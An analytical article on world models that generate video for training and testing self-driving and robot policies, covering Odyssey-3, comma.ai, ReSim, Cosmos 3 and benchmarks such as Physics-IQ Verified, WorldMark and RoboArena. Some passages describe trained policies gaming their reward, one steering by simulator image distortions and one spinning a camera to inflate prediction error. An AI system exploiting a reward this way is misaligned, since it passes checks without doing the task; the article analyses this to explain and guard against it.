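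Pixel-shifting works only near the original route, because the recording doesn't show what was behind each object. comma.ai usually limits the shift to less than 4 metres. A world model can let the car go much further from the recorded route by guessing what the hidden areas look like.

### How a policy exploits a simulator's errors

Policies can learn to use a simulator's faults as clues. comma.ai found that shifted pictures contain smears and distortions that depend on how far the car has moved from the recorded position. Heavy smearing on one side means that the car has drifted, so a policy can learn to steer back and score well by using the distortion instead of the road. Real roads produce no such smearing, so a policy that relies on it can't detect that the car is leaving its lane.

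Training on reward makes this kind of error more dangerous, because it favours whatever scores best. Suppose 100 versions of a policy all drive 10 kilometres between interventions, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1 kilometre. The version with the highest estimate will typically appear to drive about 12.5 kilometres, although it is no better than the rest. Reinforcement learning compares far more possibilities, and the simulator's errors aren't random. If one kind of mistake in the generated video reliably brings a reward, training will move the policy towards behaviour that produces it.

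A world model trained on recordings of careful drivers is especially likely to make dangerous driving look safe. Suppose a bus blocks the view at a junction, and the road behind it is clear 30 per cent of the time. Human drivers edge forward until they can see, and pull out only if the road is clear, so nearly every recording of a car pulling out shows an empty road. The model may learn this association and generate an empty road whenever the policy accelerates. A policy that pulls out without checking would then seem safe in the simulator, although it would meet oncoming traffic 70 per cent of the time in reality.

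The model has learned *p*(clear road | the driver chose to pull out), but the policy needs *p*(clear road | the car is made to pull out). The two differ because the driver's choice depended on information the model doesn't have. More recordings of the same careful drivers won't remove the difference.

ReSim, an academic driving world model, addresses this by training on both recordings of safe human driving and dangerous manoeuvres from a conventional simulator, where crashes harm no one. The ReSim paper reports that earlier models, trained only on expert driving, generated futures that were consistently safe but inaccurate. ReSim also includes a network that estimates a reward from the generated video. Using this estimate to choose among paths proposed by several policies improved results by 55.3 per cent compared with a weak policy on its own.

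Odyssey-3's training data includes physics simulation, so it may contain some crashes, but perhaps not enough road accidents for the model to predict one correctly. Engineers could easily test this by commanding the generated car to drive at a wall and checking whether it hits the wall.

A simulator can also make rare events even rarer. Odyssey's *Introducing CaliBench* warns that a simulator will hide the dangerous events it should reveal if it always produces the most likely outcome. Suppose a motorcyclist rides towards the car on the wrong side of the road in 1 of every 200 situations. In 7,200 situations, a faithful simulator would show this 36 times. If the simulator showed it only a tenth as often, the policy would see it three or four times and might never learn to give way.

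A common technique called classifier-free guidance contributes to the problem. The model makes two estimates of how to remove noise, one with its instructions (*v*₁) and one without (*v*₀), and exaggerates the difference:

*v* = *v*₀ + *w* (*v*₁ − *v*₀)

At *w* = 1, the result is the estimate with instructions. A larger *w* usually gives cleaner pictures that follow the instructions more closely, but with less variety. Odyssey found that turning guidance down restored some of the variety but also produced more video that was too malformed to score. Developers of a driving simulator can't choose the setting on looks alone, because the cleanest video may have the least realistic range of accidents.

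### PROWL and the spinning camera

In PROWL, Odyssey uses an agent to find the world model's faults and so improve the model. Air Street Press notes that most researchers do the reverse and use the model to improve the agent. Odyssey's approach is hard to do well. Early on, for example, the *Minecraft* agent kept spinning the camera on the spot.

Spinning easily causes prediction errors. At one full turn a second and 20 frames a second, the view moves 18 degrees per frame. If the camera sees 90 degrees at once, the entire picture is new after five frames, and the model has to invent most of what it shows. Its errors are large, but mostly because nobody could have predicted what was behind the player, so training on them teaches the model little about how the game works.

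A penalty like the one that stopped the spinning usually enters the reward like this:

*R* = prediction error − *λ* × KL(agent ‖ ordinary player)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's choices are from the ordinary player's, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. For example, spinning might produce an error of 10 and a divergence of 8, while digging in an unusual place produces an error of 3 and a divergence of 0.5. Spinning scores higher without the penalty (10 to 3), but digging scores higher with *λ* = 1 (2.5 to 2), so the agent looks for failures that a player might actually encounter.

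The penalty has a drawback for anyone who wants to train a policy in the repaired model. Early in reinforcement learning, a driving policy behaves nothing like an ordinary driver. It may swerve, reverse or stop on a roundabout, and the penalty discourages the fault-finding agent from exploring exactly these situations. Engineers could apply a similar penalty to the driving policy to keep it in situations where the model has improved, but the policy would then be less free to discover new ways of driving.

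Games are also much easier to use in this way than roads. In *Minecraft*, researchers can carry out any action in the real game and compare the result with the prediction. Doing the same on a road would be dangerous if the action were, for example, swerving in front of a lorry. A version of PROWL for driving would have to rely on existing recordings, conventional simulators or a test track, each of which covers only part of what happens on an Indian street.

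### Generated roads for testing, and another road trial

Generated video can also test a policy trained elsewhere, and Nvidia built OmniDreams for this purpose. Many existing simulators reconstruct a real street from recordings. Their images are very realistic, but according to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), these simulators struggle with fast-changing or new scenes. OmniDreams instead generates the scene and updates it in response to the policy's actions. In an Nvidia demonstration, both Alpamayo 1 and a human driver steer through a street that the model generates in real time.

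A simulator doesn't need to be as accurate for testing as for training. Engineers choosing between two policies only need to rank them correctly, so an error that makes both look 20 per cent better does no harm. The policy also can't adapt to the simulator's faults if its developers never train it in the simulator, but they gradually lose this protection if they keep adjusting the policy until it passes the test.

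OmniDreams, ReSim, comma.ai and Odyssey use generated driving in rather different ways:

| Project | Use of generated driving | How developers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Odyssey-3 | Trains a policy entirely in generated video | Real roads in India, compared with training on real footage |
| comma.ai | Trains a driver-assistance policy | Closed-loop simulation and real roads |
| ReSim | Predicts the results of good and bad driving and helps choose a path | NAVSIM and generated scenes |
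| OmniDreams | Tests policies in closed loop | Alpamayo 1 and a human driver in generated streets |

A project in Shanghai is the closest match to Odyssey's road test. kashyap7x, a Substack newsletter, describes a policy that first learned by imitating a large set of real driving recordings. Its developers reconstructed scenes from the recordings and used a second model to make other road users behave dangerously, such as by cutting in. The policy then trained in these scenes with reinforcement learning. On real roads it drove 200 kilometres without an intervention, passing construction sites and partly hidden pedestrians, sometimes in rain or poor light.

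In this design, the model still learns the basics from real driving, and simulation adds situations that are scarce in recordings. This is a more cautious use of a simulator than Odyssey's. It also uses the simulator's main strength, which is generating events such as near-misses that can't be safely recorded in large numbers. There is little to gain from generating ordinary driving, because it is easy to record.

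The Shanghai figure also shows why a distance is more useful than a ratio. If interventions occur independently, a policy that averages *d* kilometres between them has an exp(−200/*d*) chance of completing 200 kilometres without one. That chance is 5 per cent when *d* is about 67, so the result is good evidence that the policy can average at least 67 kilometres between interventions on roads like those in the test. Without a distance for either kind of policy in India, we can't tell whether Odyssey's cars come close to that.

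## What the physics and interaction benchmarks measure

Outsiders can't repeat Odyssey's road test or robot demonstrations, but other developers have tested their models on both benchmarks the company cites for Odyssey-3. Physics-IQ Verified tests whether a model can continue a video of a physical experiment. WorldMark tests whether a generated world responds properly when a user moves through it. Neither involves a robot, so a high score is only indirect evidence about control.

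### How Physics-IQ Verified scores a prediction

The benchmark contains 66 experiments with solid objects, fluids, heat, light and magnetism. In one, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. Researchers ran each experiment twice and filmed both runs from three angles, producing 396 videos. They recorded at 3840 × 2160 pixels and 30 frames per second, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Physics-IQ*.

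Each video lasts eight seconds. In the video-to-video test, the model receives the first three seconds (90 frames at 30 frames per second) and a written description, then generates the remaining five seconds (150 frames). In the image-to-video test, it starts from a single frame, so it must estimate the speed of anything already moving. The model continues only the 198 videos from the first take. The second take shows how much the result varies when people repeat the experiment.

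Scoring begins with software that compares neighbouring frames and marks the pixels that change. It does this for the real ending and the generated one. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, describe four metrics:

- Spatial overlap compares where anything moved during the five seconds.
- Spatiotemporal overlap compares where things moved at each moment.
- Weighted spatial overlap compares where things moved and for how much of the time.
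- Pixel error is the mean squared difference between the two videos' pixels.

A ball that takes the right path half a second late therefore does well on the first metric and badly on the second.

The software calculates each overlap by dividing the area marked in both videos by the area marked in at least one. Suppose the ball's path covers 1,000 pixels in each video and the paths share 500. The overlap is 500 / 1,500, or about 0.33. If the two real takes share 800 pixels, their overlap is 800 / 1,200, or about 0.67. The model's overlap is half that of a repeated experiment, so its ratio is 0.5.

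The score for one video is the average of four such ratios:

*s* = ¼ [ *c*(*v*₁/*r*₁) + *c*(*v*₂/*r*₂) + *c*(*v*₃/*r*₃) + *c*(*r*₄/*v*₄) ]

Each *v* compares the generated video with the first take, and each *r* compares the second take with the first. The numbers 1 to 3 refer to the overlaps, and 4 refers to the pixel error. The pixel error ratio is inverted because a lower error is better. The function *c* caps each ratio at 1. If the overlaps give ratios of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and the pixel error gives 0.7, the score is 2.2 / 4 = 0.55.

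The final score is the average over all 198 videos, multiplied by 100. A model would score 100 if its videos matched the first take as closely as the second take does. Odyssey-3 Pro's 66.1 measures how close its videos were on average, not the share of experiments it got right. It could have come close on every experiment, or matched some perfectly and failed on others.

Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge that a model loses points for a physically plausible ending that differs from the filmed one. The metrics also don't check whether energy or momentum stays constant where it should.

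### What the audit corrected

The original Physics-IQ appeared in 2025. Developers quickly adopted it, and some began to optimise their models for it. With advice from two of the benchmark's creators, Rädsch and colleagues audited it and changed more than half of its 198 test cases.

The written descriptions, or prompts, were unclear for 69 videos. The prompt for the tennis ball didn't indicate its speed, and in one model's video the ball stopped. The new prompt specifies that the ball hits the duck. The auditors also added standard wording that the camera is fixed and nothing else is in the scene. Without that wording, one model had added a hand that touched a duck on a table.

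Another 59 videos, some of which also had unclear prompts, contained movement unrelated to the experiment. For example, when a mechanical grabber drops an object, the grabber also moves, and the original metrics rewarded models for predicting the grabber's motion. The auditors froze those parts of the picture.

They also changed the formula. The original added up the overlaps for all videos before dividing the model's total by the total for real takes, which gave less weight to experiments that vary a lot between takes. The new one calculates a ratio for each experiment and averages them. For example, if two real takes overlap by 0.8 in one experiment and 0.2 in another, and a model reaches 0.4 and 0.2, the original formula gives 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6, while the new one gives (0.5 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.75.

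The audit tested six image-to-video models, each four times. The last column shows the standard deviation of the new score between those runs.

| Model | Original score | Verified score | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 | 0.6 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 | 0.8 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 | 0.6 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 | 2.4 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 | 0.8 |
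| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 | 1.8 |

Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, and P-Video from fourth to last. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The two rankings agree on 11 of the 15 possible pairs of the six models and disagree on four, so tau is (11 − 4) / 15, which the paper gives as 0.46. Resampling the videos barely altered either ranking, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the change.

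Much of the change came from the prompts. New wording alone doubled Sora 2's score on the original metrics, from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because the camera stopped drifting. Sora 2 had not improved at physics, so the benchmark partly measures how well a model follows instructions. The new prompts lowered Wan 2.2's score, and with the old ones it would have tied with Grok for first place.

A company can also change a model on its servers without renaming it. With identical prompts and scoring, Sora 2 scored 40.6 in one run in October 2025 but averaged 15.7 in April 2026. Anyone who repeats Odyssey's test later will need to know which version produced the 66.1.

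### The best of eight attempts

At launch, Odyssey said that 66.1 was the highest score reported on the video-to-video leaderboard. Popa notes that the score counts only the best of eight attempts per task.

Taking the best attempt raises a score even if the model is no better. One roll of a die averages 3.5, while the highest of eight rolls averages about 5.7. For attempts that are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected best of eight is:

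average + 1.42 × standard deviation

The important number is therefore how much Odyssey-3 Pro's score varies between attempts at the same task. Popa's report gives neither this variation nor the score for a single attempt, but the audit allows a rough estimate of the variation for other models. If chance affects each video separately, the score for one video varies about 14 (√198) times as much as the average over 198 videos. The averages for four of the six models varied by 0.6 to 0.8 points between full runs, which implies a variation of about 8 to 11 points for a single video.

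| Spread between attempts at one task | Gain from the best of eight | Average single attempt behind a score of 66.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4.3 | 61.8 |
| 5 points | 7.1 | 59.0 |
| 8 points | 11.4 | 54.7 |
| 11 points | 15.7 | 50.4 |

The lower rows probably exaggerate the effect for Odyssey-3, because it starts from three seconds of video, which leaves less room for runs to differ than the single frame given to the audited models. The estimate is also based on only four runs per model, and real scores don't exactly follow a normal distribution. Still, a gain of several points is likely and could easily decide which model ranks first.

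If Odyssey had run the whole benchmark eight times and reported the best run, the score would rise by only about one point, because the spread between runs is 0.6 to 0.8 points. Choosing the best result separately for each of the 198 tasks raises the score far more, because an unlucky result on one task can be dropped without losing good results on the others.

The meaning of the result also depends on how the best attempt was chosen, which Popa doesn't explain. If the developers scored all eight against the real ending and kept the highest, the result shows that a good prediction was somewhere among the eight. A robot couldn't use that method, because it would have to know the future. If a second network chose the most plausible video without seeing the ending, a robot could do the same, with eight times the computation for the predictions. The gain would be smaller, though, because the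 network wouldn't always choose the best video. With a correlation of 0.5 between the network's ratings and the true scores, and a spread of 8 points, the gain would be about 5.7 points instead of 11.4.

There is a reasonable case for allowing several attempts when an experiment can end in more than one way, because even an accurate model may miss the filmed ending in a single attempt. But allowing eight attempts also hides errors in how likely the model makes each ending. Suppose a stick falls left or right equally often, and a model shows it falling right only 20 per cent of the time. At least one of its eight attempts will fall right 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), so the model will usually get credit whichever way the filmed stick fell.

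Odyssey's own benchmark, CaliBench, measures this kind of error by comparing a model's range of outcomes with the real one. When Odyssey released the benchmark, it asked developers to publish their results next to their usual quality scores and wrote that the best current models were far from solving the problem. A CaliBench result for Odyssey-3 would be useful alongside the 66.1.

The leaderboard comparison includes models from Nvidia and Black Forest Labs, but Popa doesn't report how many attempts they had. If their scores come from single attempts, part of Odyssey's lead comes from having more attempts. Entries can also differ in how their prompts are written. Rädsch and colleagues note that Nvidia's official image-to-video entry for Cosmos 3 used prompts from PhyT2V, a method in which a language model repeatedly revises the prompt. In their test, having a language model expand the prompts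 raised Cosmos3-Nano's score by about one point.

Odyssey-3 Pro's score of 66.1 is nearly twice Grok's 34.8, but this doesn't mean it predicts physics twice as well, because Grok was given only one frame and one attempt per task in each run. The record on the original benchmark at the time of the audit, 62.6, isn't comparable either, because the formula, prompts and videos have changed. The average of all eight attempts for each model on the leaderboard would be the most informative figure, and Odyssey could calculate it from videos it has already generated.

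### How WorldMark tests a response

Physics-IQ videos involve no user control, while WorldMark adds a user who in effect presses keys to walk through a generated scene and look around.

*WorldMark* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 realistic scenes and 25 stylised ones, in styles from oil painting to *Minecraft*, with a first-person and a third-person image of each. For each of these 100 images, a vision-language model picked five suitable movement sequences from a set of 15, avoiding ones such as a long sidestep in a narrow corridor. This gives 500 cases. The sequences range in difficulty from one command over 20 seconds to three commands over 60 seconds.

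World models accept controls in different forms, including key presses, written captions and exact camera paths, so Xu and colleagues defined six shared commands: forward, backward, step left, step right, turn left and turn right. A small program called an adapter translates these commands for each model. Every model keeps its own walking speed, since the researchers had no neutral way to choose a common one.

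WorldMark's nine metrics cover movement, memory and picture quality:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Direction accuracy | Whether the view moves in the commanded direction |
| Direction purity | Whether it moves only in that direction |
| Response latency | How soon it obeys a new command |
| Motion stability | Whether it keeps moving without stalling or slowing down |
| Local memory | Whether the scene avoids sudden changes between frames |
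| Global memory | Whether its three-dimensional shape stays consistent |
| Revisit memory | Whether a place looks the same after the user turns away and back |
| Perceptual quality | How clear the picture is |
| Aesthetic quality | How attractive it is |

The formula for response latency first finds the delay, *τ*, and then turns it into a score:

*τ* = (first time *t* at which *v*(*t*) ≥ ½ *V*) − *t*₀

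score = 1 − min(*τ*, *L*) / *L*

Here *t*₀ is the moment of the new command, *L* is how long the command lasts, *v*(*t*) is the speed of the commanded movement averaged over half a second, and *V* is a speed the model normally sustains. If the user switches from turning to walking for 20 seconds, and the view takes 3 seconds to reach half its usual walking speed, the score is 1 − 3/20 = 0.85, or 85 out of 100. A shorter delay gives a higher score, and the score is zero if the view never reaches half speed.

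This scale suits games better than robots. For a 20-second command, a score of 99 means a delay of 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels almost 3 metres. The metric counts delay only within the generated video, so a model that responds in the very next frame gets an excellent score even if it takes a minute to compute that frame.

In realistic first-person scenes, eight of the ten models tested scored above 88 for moving in the right direction when told to walk, but their stability and response times varied widely. HY-GameCraft 1.0 scored 89.1 for direction when walking and 2.7 when turning, so it barely turned on command. DreamX-World responded fastest on average but was among the least stable when turning.

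The researchers checked their metrics against the judgements of 40 people who compared pairs of videos. When two videos' scores on a metric differed by more than 10 points, people who had a preference agreed with the metric 85 per cent of the time on average. This is good evidence for the metrics when differences are large, but the check didn't cover smaller ones.

### Odyssey's WorldMark scores

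Odyssey ran WorldMark on its own model, which ranked first in three of the four categories. 杨 gives its scores as 77.2 for stylised first-person scenes, 79.0 for realistic third-person scenes and 76.3 for stylised third-person scenes. Odyssey-3 didn't lead in realistic first-person scenes, arguably the category closest to the view from a robot or car. Neither 杨 nor Popa reports its score there.

Xu and colleagues publish nine separate metrics and don't combine them in their main comparison, so Odyssey's single figures depend on how the metrics are averaged. Two simple averaging methods give an idea of how the competing models compare. One gives each of the nine metrics equal weight. The other counts walking and turning separately for the four movement metrics, which makes 13 numbers and gives movement more weight.

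| Category | Odyssey-3 | Best of the ten models, nine metrics | Best of the ten models, 13 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person, realistic | Not reported | 83.0 (Lyra 2.0) | 84.4 (Lyra 2.0) |
| First-person, stylised | 77.2 | 77.2 (AlayaWorld) | 77.0 (LingBot-World) |
| Third-person, realistic | 79.0 | 76.3 (HY-World 1.5) | 76.9 (HY-World 1.5) |
| Third-person, stylised | 76.3 | 74.4 (HY-World 1.5) | 75.1 (HY-World 1.5) |

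Odyssey-3 leads by two or three points at most, and by almost nothing in stylised first-person scenes. Odyssey may have used another method or compared its model with different versions, so the table can't confirm or overturn its ranking, but it does show that the choice of method could affect which model comes first. Odyssey could remove the doubt by publishing all nine metrics, which would also show whether Odyssey-3 does well because it responds quickly to commands or because its pictures look good.

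The third-person categories had fewer competitors because only five of the ten models support that view. It is also harder for those five, whose direction accuracy for turning was 13.9 points lower on average when a character was in the picture. A high score in these categories is still a useful result for Odyssey, since its preview lets users walk around in third person.

Xu and colleagues left out closed commercial systems such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, because people can operate them only by hand on a website and nobody can repeat the test exactly. Ranking first in this comparison therefore does not make a model the best of all world models. Several of WorldMark's researchers work at Alaya Lab, which also develops AlayaWorld. This is a potential conflict of interest, but it does not favour Odyssey.

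Meituan LongCat, the AI team of a Chinese delivery company, has a rival benchmark that does include Genie 3. It tests 20 models on movement, changing events and switching between viewpoints, and no model leads on everything. Interactive world models are best at navigation but produce worse pictures than ordinary video generators.

### Whether good prediction means good control

Odyssey's argument holds only if better scores on these benchmarks go with better control of its machines. Robot experiments by Pai and colleagues offer some support for this, because their decoder almost always succeeded when given features from a real video of the correct future.

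Nvidia's Cosmos 3 fits the same pattern. Nvidia reports that it led the Physics-IQ, R-Bench and PAI-Bench leaderboards, and according to the company's technical report, a version of it ranked first on RoboArena, which compares robot policies. But Nvidia trained that version further for control, and the model family benefits from the company's large budget and robot data. Results from one family can't show that skill at prediction made the policy good.

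A high prediction score can also hide the errors that matter most for controlling a robot. Suppose an arm is pushing a plug into a socket, and the moving parts cover 40,000 pixels, of which the prongs cover 400. If a model puts the prongs entirely in the wrong place but predicts everything else correctly, the spatial overlap is still 39,600 / 40,400, or 98 per cent, even though the predicted plug misses the socket.

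Control also requires predicting how different actions change the outcome. Suppose two models predict where a cup will end up after a gentle or a hard push. The first always places the cup 5 centimetres too far left but correctly predicts that the hard push sends it off the table. The second is within 1 centimetre on most recordings, because most pushes are gentle, but predicts the same outcome for both pushes. The second would do better on a test made from those recordings, but a robot choosing how hard to push would need the first. Physics-IQ can't measure this difference because the models it tests don't choose any actions.

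WorldMark includes actions, but only those that move the viewpoint or the character. Xu and colleagues deliberately don't score how objects move within the scene. The benchmark has no actions like pushing a cup, so it is more relevant to drones and cars than to robot arms.

Realistic pictures are even weaker evidence, because the original Physics-IQ study in 2025 found that how real a model's videos looked was largely unrelated to how well they matched the experiments. The models it tested were primitive by current standards; one of them, VideoPoet, generated eight frames a second at 128 × 224 pixels (Motamed, 2026). The finding might not hold for models that have since improved in both realism and physical accuracy.

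More recent tests still show that models can look right without behaving correctly. Among the ten models tested in WorldMark's realistic first-person scenes, those with better picture quality tended to respond more slowly to walking commands (a correlation of −0.82). Yume 1.5 had the clearest pictures and the slowest responses. But ten models is a small sample, and Yume takes its commands through written captions, which may explain its delay better than its picture quality does. Meituan LongCat also found that skill at navigation is largely independent of other abilities. Among the models in its test that take text commands, Yume came first for navigation but near the bottom for changing events in a scene.

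Einsia AI released another test on the day Odyssey-3 launched. It examines whether models understand physical laws, using scenes such as a falling ball, light hitting a mirror and melting ice with a stone inside. The best score was 57, according to 机器之心's *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考！直面「物理规律理解」，最高仅57分* (2026), which contrasts this with the clear pictures and smooth motion that current models produce. The test uses a different scale from Physics-IQ, so the score doesn't show how Odyssey-3 would do.

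Prediction and control are probably linked, at least for policies that use a video model's features, but how strongly is unclear. A lead of a few points on either benchmark is weak evidence that a model would control a robot better. Odyssey could measure the link directly, since it has several generations of base models and presumably many saved versions from their training. Its engineers could score each version on Physics-IQ, train the same decoder on top of it with the same demonstrations, and count how often the robot succeeds.

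Comparing the two rankings would take more than a few versions. With four versions, the rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24, and with six, one time in 720. Video games would be the cheapest place to start.

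## Other ways to build one model for many machines

If predicting video is good preparation for control, policies that start from video models should beat others. Several laboratories use different starting points. Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence, a robotics startup, begin with models trained on images and text. Meta's model predicts how a video continues without generating images. Nvidia trains Cosmos 3 on text, images, video, sound and recorded actions together. Of these systems, Cosmos 3 has the fullest public documentation.

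### Cosmos 3

Nvidia released Cosmos 3 at the end of May 2026 in versions with 16 and 64 billion parameters, and added a 4-billion-parameter version in July. It is a *mixture of transformers*, in which every layer has two sets of parameters. One set, the reasoner, reads text and images and writes text one token at a time. The other, the generator, produces images, video, sound and actions by removing noise.

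The two sets are connected through attention, which passes information from the reasoner to the generator but not back, so the generator's half-finished pictures never affect the reasoner's text. If the instruction is to put a screwdriver on the top shelf, the generator can use the reasoner's processing of those words when it computes the movement. Both sets begin as copies of a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about pictures.

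Actions from different machines need a common format. *Cosmos 3* describes most actions as changes in position and orientation, using three numbers for position and six for orientation. A car needs those nine numbers, a single arm needs ten (the tenth is how far the gripper is open), and a humanoid needs 29. A person wearing a head camera needs 57, because the format includes the position of every fingertip. If two different arms each move the gripper 2 centimetres forward, the numbers are the same even though the joints turn by different amounts.

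A simple calculation then converts each action into the form the transformer uses:

*z* = *W*ₖ *x* + *b*ₖ

Here *x* is the action, *k* is the type of machine, and *z* is the list of numbers that enters the transformer. Each type of machine has its own *W*ₖ and *b*ₖ, and a similar calculation converts the output back. If *z* had 4,096 numbers, *W*ₖ for a single arm would have 40,960, a tiny fraction of the model's 16 billion parameters. As in Odyssey-3, only the ends are specific to a type of machine, and the rest of the model is shared. But Nvidia trains the ends and the shared part together, on several types of machine at once.

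The same network can do three jobs, depending on which part of its input is noise:

- With known actions and noisy video, it predicts what the actions will cause.
- With known video and noisy actions, it is an inverse dynamics model.
- With noise in both, it is a policy that generates a movement and a video of the expected result.

In Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026), Ming-Yu Liu, who heads Nvidia's Cosmos Lab, stresses the recorded actions, which he says make Cosmos a model of how machines move as well as of how scenes look. The actions are a small part of the data. NVIDIA's *Cosmos3-Edge-Policy-DROID* (2026), the documentation for a small robot-control version, lists 348 million videos and 7 million action samples for training the generator. In a later training stage, which Nvidia calls mid-training, actions made up a quarter of the mixture. The documentation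 also lists 340 million samples of YouTube video, so Nvidia depends on internet video at least as heavily as Odyssey does.

### Whether one machine's data helps another

A shared model is most useful if data from one machine improves it for the others. Nvidia tested this by training on one kind of machine alone and then on pairs. It measured predicted video by its peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as the pixel error falls:

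PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

Adding driving data raised the PSNR of video prediction for two robot arms by about 0.9, which corresponds to a 19 per cent lower squared error (10^(−0.09) ≈ 0.81). Adding robot data changed the PSNR for driving by between −0.19 and +0.06, so it gave little or no benefit there.

Driving did benefit from robot data when the model also had to choose actions. Adding data from one of the robots reduced the squared error of the model's driving actions from 0.083 to 0.028, while data from another robot reduced it only to 0.072.

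The paired models trained for 4,000 steps and the others for 2,000, so that each saw the same amount of data from the machine being tested. Some of the gain could therefore come from longer training. All the scores compare predictions with recordings, and none of the machines was a drone. Still, this comparison is better public evidence for sharing a model between cars and arms than separate demonstrations would be, because it measures what the sharing contributes.

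Ropedia, a Singapore startup, applies the same idea to human hands. Its W0 model, released with four universities on 19 October, predicts first-person video from the movements of the camera and hands. The training data contains about 10,000 hours of people and 3,000 hours of robots, according to 智东西's *NTU华人教授团队发布世界模型，五大评测领先英伟达Cosmos 3* (2026). On one benchmark, W0 beat an earlier model, DreamDojo, after fine-tuning on 1 per cent as much data. If human hands can substitute for robots to this extent, head-camera footage is more useful than its lack of control signals suggests. However, W0's benchmarks tested video prediction, not control.

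### How RoboArena compares policies

To turn Cosmos 3 into a robot policy, Nvidia trained the 16-billion-parameter version further on DROID, a public dataset of 350 hours of demonstrations. The demonstrations cover 564 scenes but only one type of robot, a Franka arm with a two-finger gripper. The policy outputs the next 32 sets of joint positions, at 15 per second, along with predicted video. Nvidia gave it a new action encoder and decoder, so the common movement format helped with earlier training but isn't used to control the arm.

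Nvidia then submitted the policy to RoboArena, a ranking based on real robots in many laboratories. Anyone with a DROID robot can take part:

1. The evaluator chooses a task and a setting.
2. Two policies attempt the task on the same robot. The test is double-blind, so the evaluator doesn't know which policy is which.
3. The evaluator judges which did better.
4. RoboArena combines the judgements from all laboratories into a rating for each policy.

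A standard way to calculate such ratings, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes:

*p*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*ᴮ − *r*ᴬ))

The ratings *r* are those that best fit the results. If A beats B 60 per cent of the time, A's rating is 0.41 higher than B's. If B also beats C 60 per cent of the time, the model predicts that A will beat C 69 per cent of the time, even without a direct comparison between them. RoboArena's own calculation may include further adjustments.

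Blind tests on tasks that the developer didn't choose are much stronger evidence than a company's own video. But they don't show how reliable a policy is, because the better of two policies may still fail most of the time. A small lead is also weak evidence that one policy is better, since with 60 wins in 100 comparisons, the 95 per cent range for the true win rate is about 50 to 70 per cent.

Nvidia's policy ranked first on 30 May 2026. *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* (Feng, 2026) reports that within days Spirit AI, a Chinese company, said its own model had taken the top position.

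RoboArena could test Odyssey's claims about robot arms if Odyssey trained a decoder on DROID and submitted the policy for other laboratories to judge. It can't test whether one model suits many machines, because every robot in it is the same type. Cosmos 3 is easier for outsiders to examine because Nvidia has published its weights under a licence that allows commercial use.

### Vision-language-action models

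A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts as a vision-language model, which engineers train on robot demonstrations to turn camera images and an instruction into movements.

Early designs chose each movement from a fixed set, as a language model chooses words. If a joint turns through 180 degrees and the set has 256 positions for it, neighbouring positions are 0.7 degrees apart. At the end of a 70-centimetre arm, that is nearly 9 millimetres, enough to miss a socket. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, from April 2025, avoids this with a small additional network that generates continuous movements by flow matching. Many decoders for video models work the same way, so the main difference between models like π0.5 and those built on video models is what the large network learned first.

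π0.5 also writes itself a short instruction before moving. Told to clean a kitchen, it might first produce "pick up the plate" and then the movements for that step. This is a natural strength of a model that has learned from text. Written descriptions of homes often mention that a lamp needs plugging in, whereas a video model has to learn it from watching people do it. On the other hand, captioned pictures reveal little about how fast a cup slides when pushed. A VLA has to learn that mostly from robot demonstrations.

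Google DeepMind's models are the most prominent examples of a VLA that controls several robot bodies. In September 2025, the company reported that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could transfer skills between a two-arm research robot and a humanoid without further training for each task. Gemini Robotics 2 followed in July 2026. It controls a humanoid's whole body, but its dexterity still lagged, according to *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026). *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the newest version, released on 10 November, as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety. Like Odyssey's demonstrations, these are the developer's own accounts.

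### Head-to-head results

RoboLab-120, a simulation benchmark from Nvidia with 120 tasks for a DROID arm, allows a direct comparison between VLAs and world-action models. The success rates below are for the standard wording of each instruction and come from *Cosmos 3* and Black Forest Labs.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Action | World-action | 7 billion | about 42% |
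| Cosmos 3 Nano | World-action | 16 billion | 36.8% |
| BiMind v0.1 | VLA | Not given | 33.3% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano without mid-training | World-action | 16 billion | 28.1% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 3.3 billion | 28.0% |
| DreamZero | World-action | 14 billion | 25.7% |
| Cosmos 3 Edge | World-action | 4 billion | 22.9% |
| π0-FAST | VLA | 3 billion | 15.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 3 billion | 7.2% |
| π0 | VLA | 3.3 billion | 5.0% |

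The two best models in the table predict video, but video pretraining alone doesn't explain their lead. Without mid-training, Cosmos 3 Nano does no better than π0.5, which has about a fifth as many parameters. Nvidia credits the improvement from mid-training to action data from many machines, but mid-training also added 74.7 million selected videos, including some of robotics, driving and physics, so their effects can't be separated in this experiment. π0.5 beats Cosmos 3 Edge, which is a similar size, by five points.

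Scores also vary widely within each family. The four VLAs with published sizes have nearly the same number of parameters, yet their scores range from 5 to 28 per cent. How developers train a policy evidently matters at least as much as the family it belongs to.

Nvidia ran each policy ten times per task, or 1,200 times in all. If the attempts are independent, a gap of less than about 3.5 points between two models could be due to chance. π0.5's lead over DreamZero is smaller than that, but Cosmos 3 Nano's 8.8-point lead over π0.5 is well above it.

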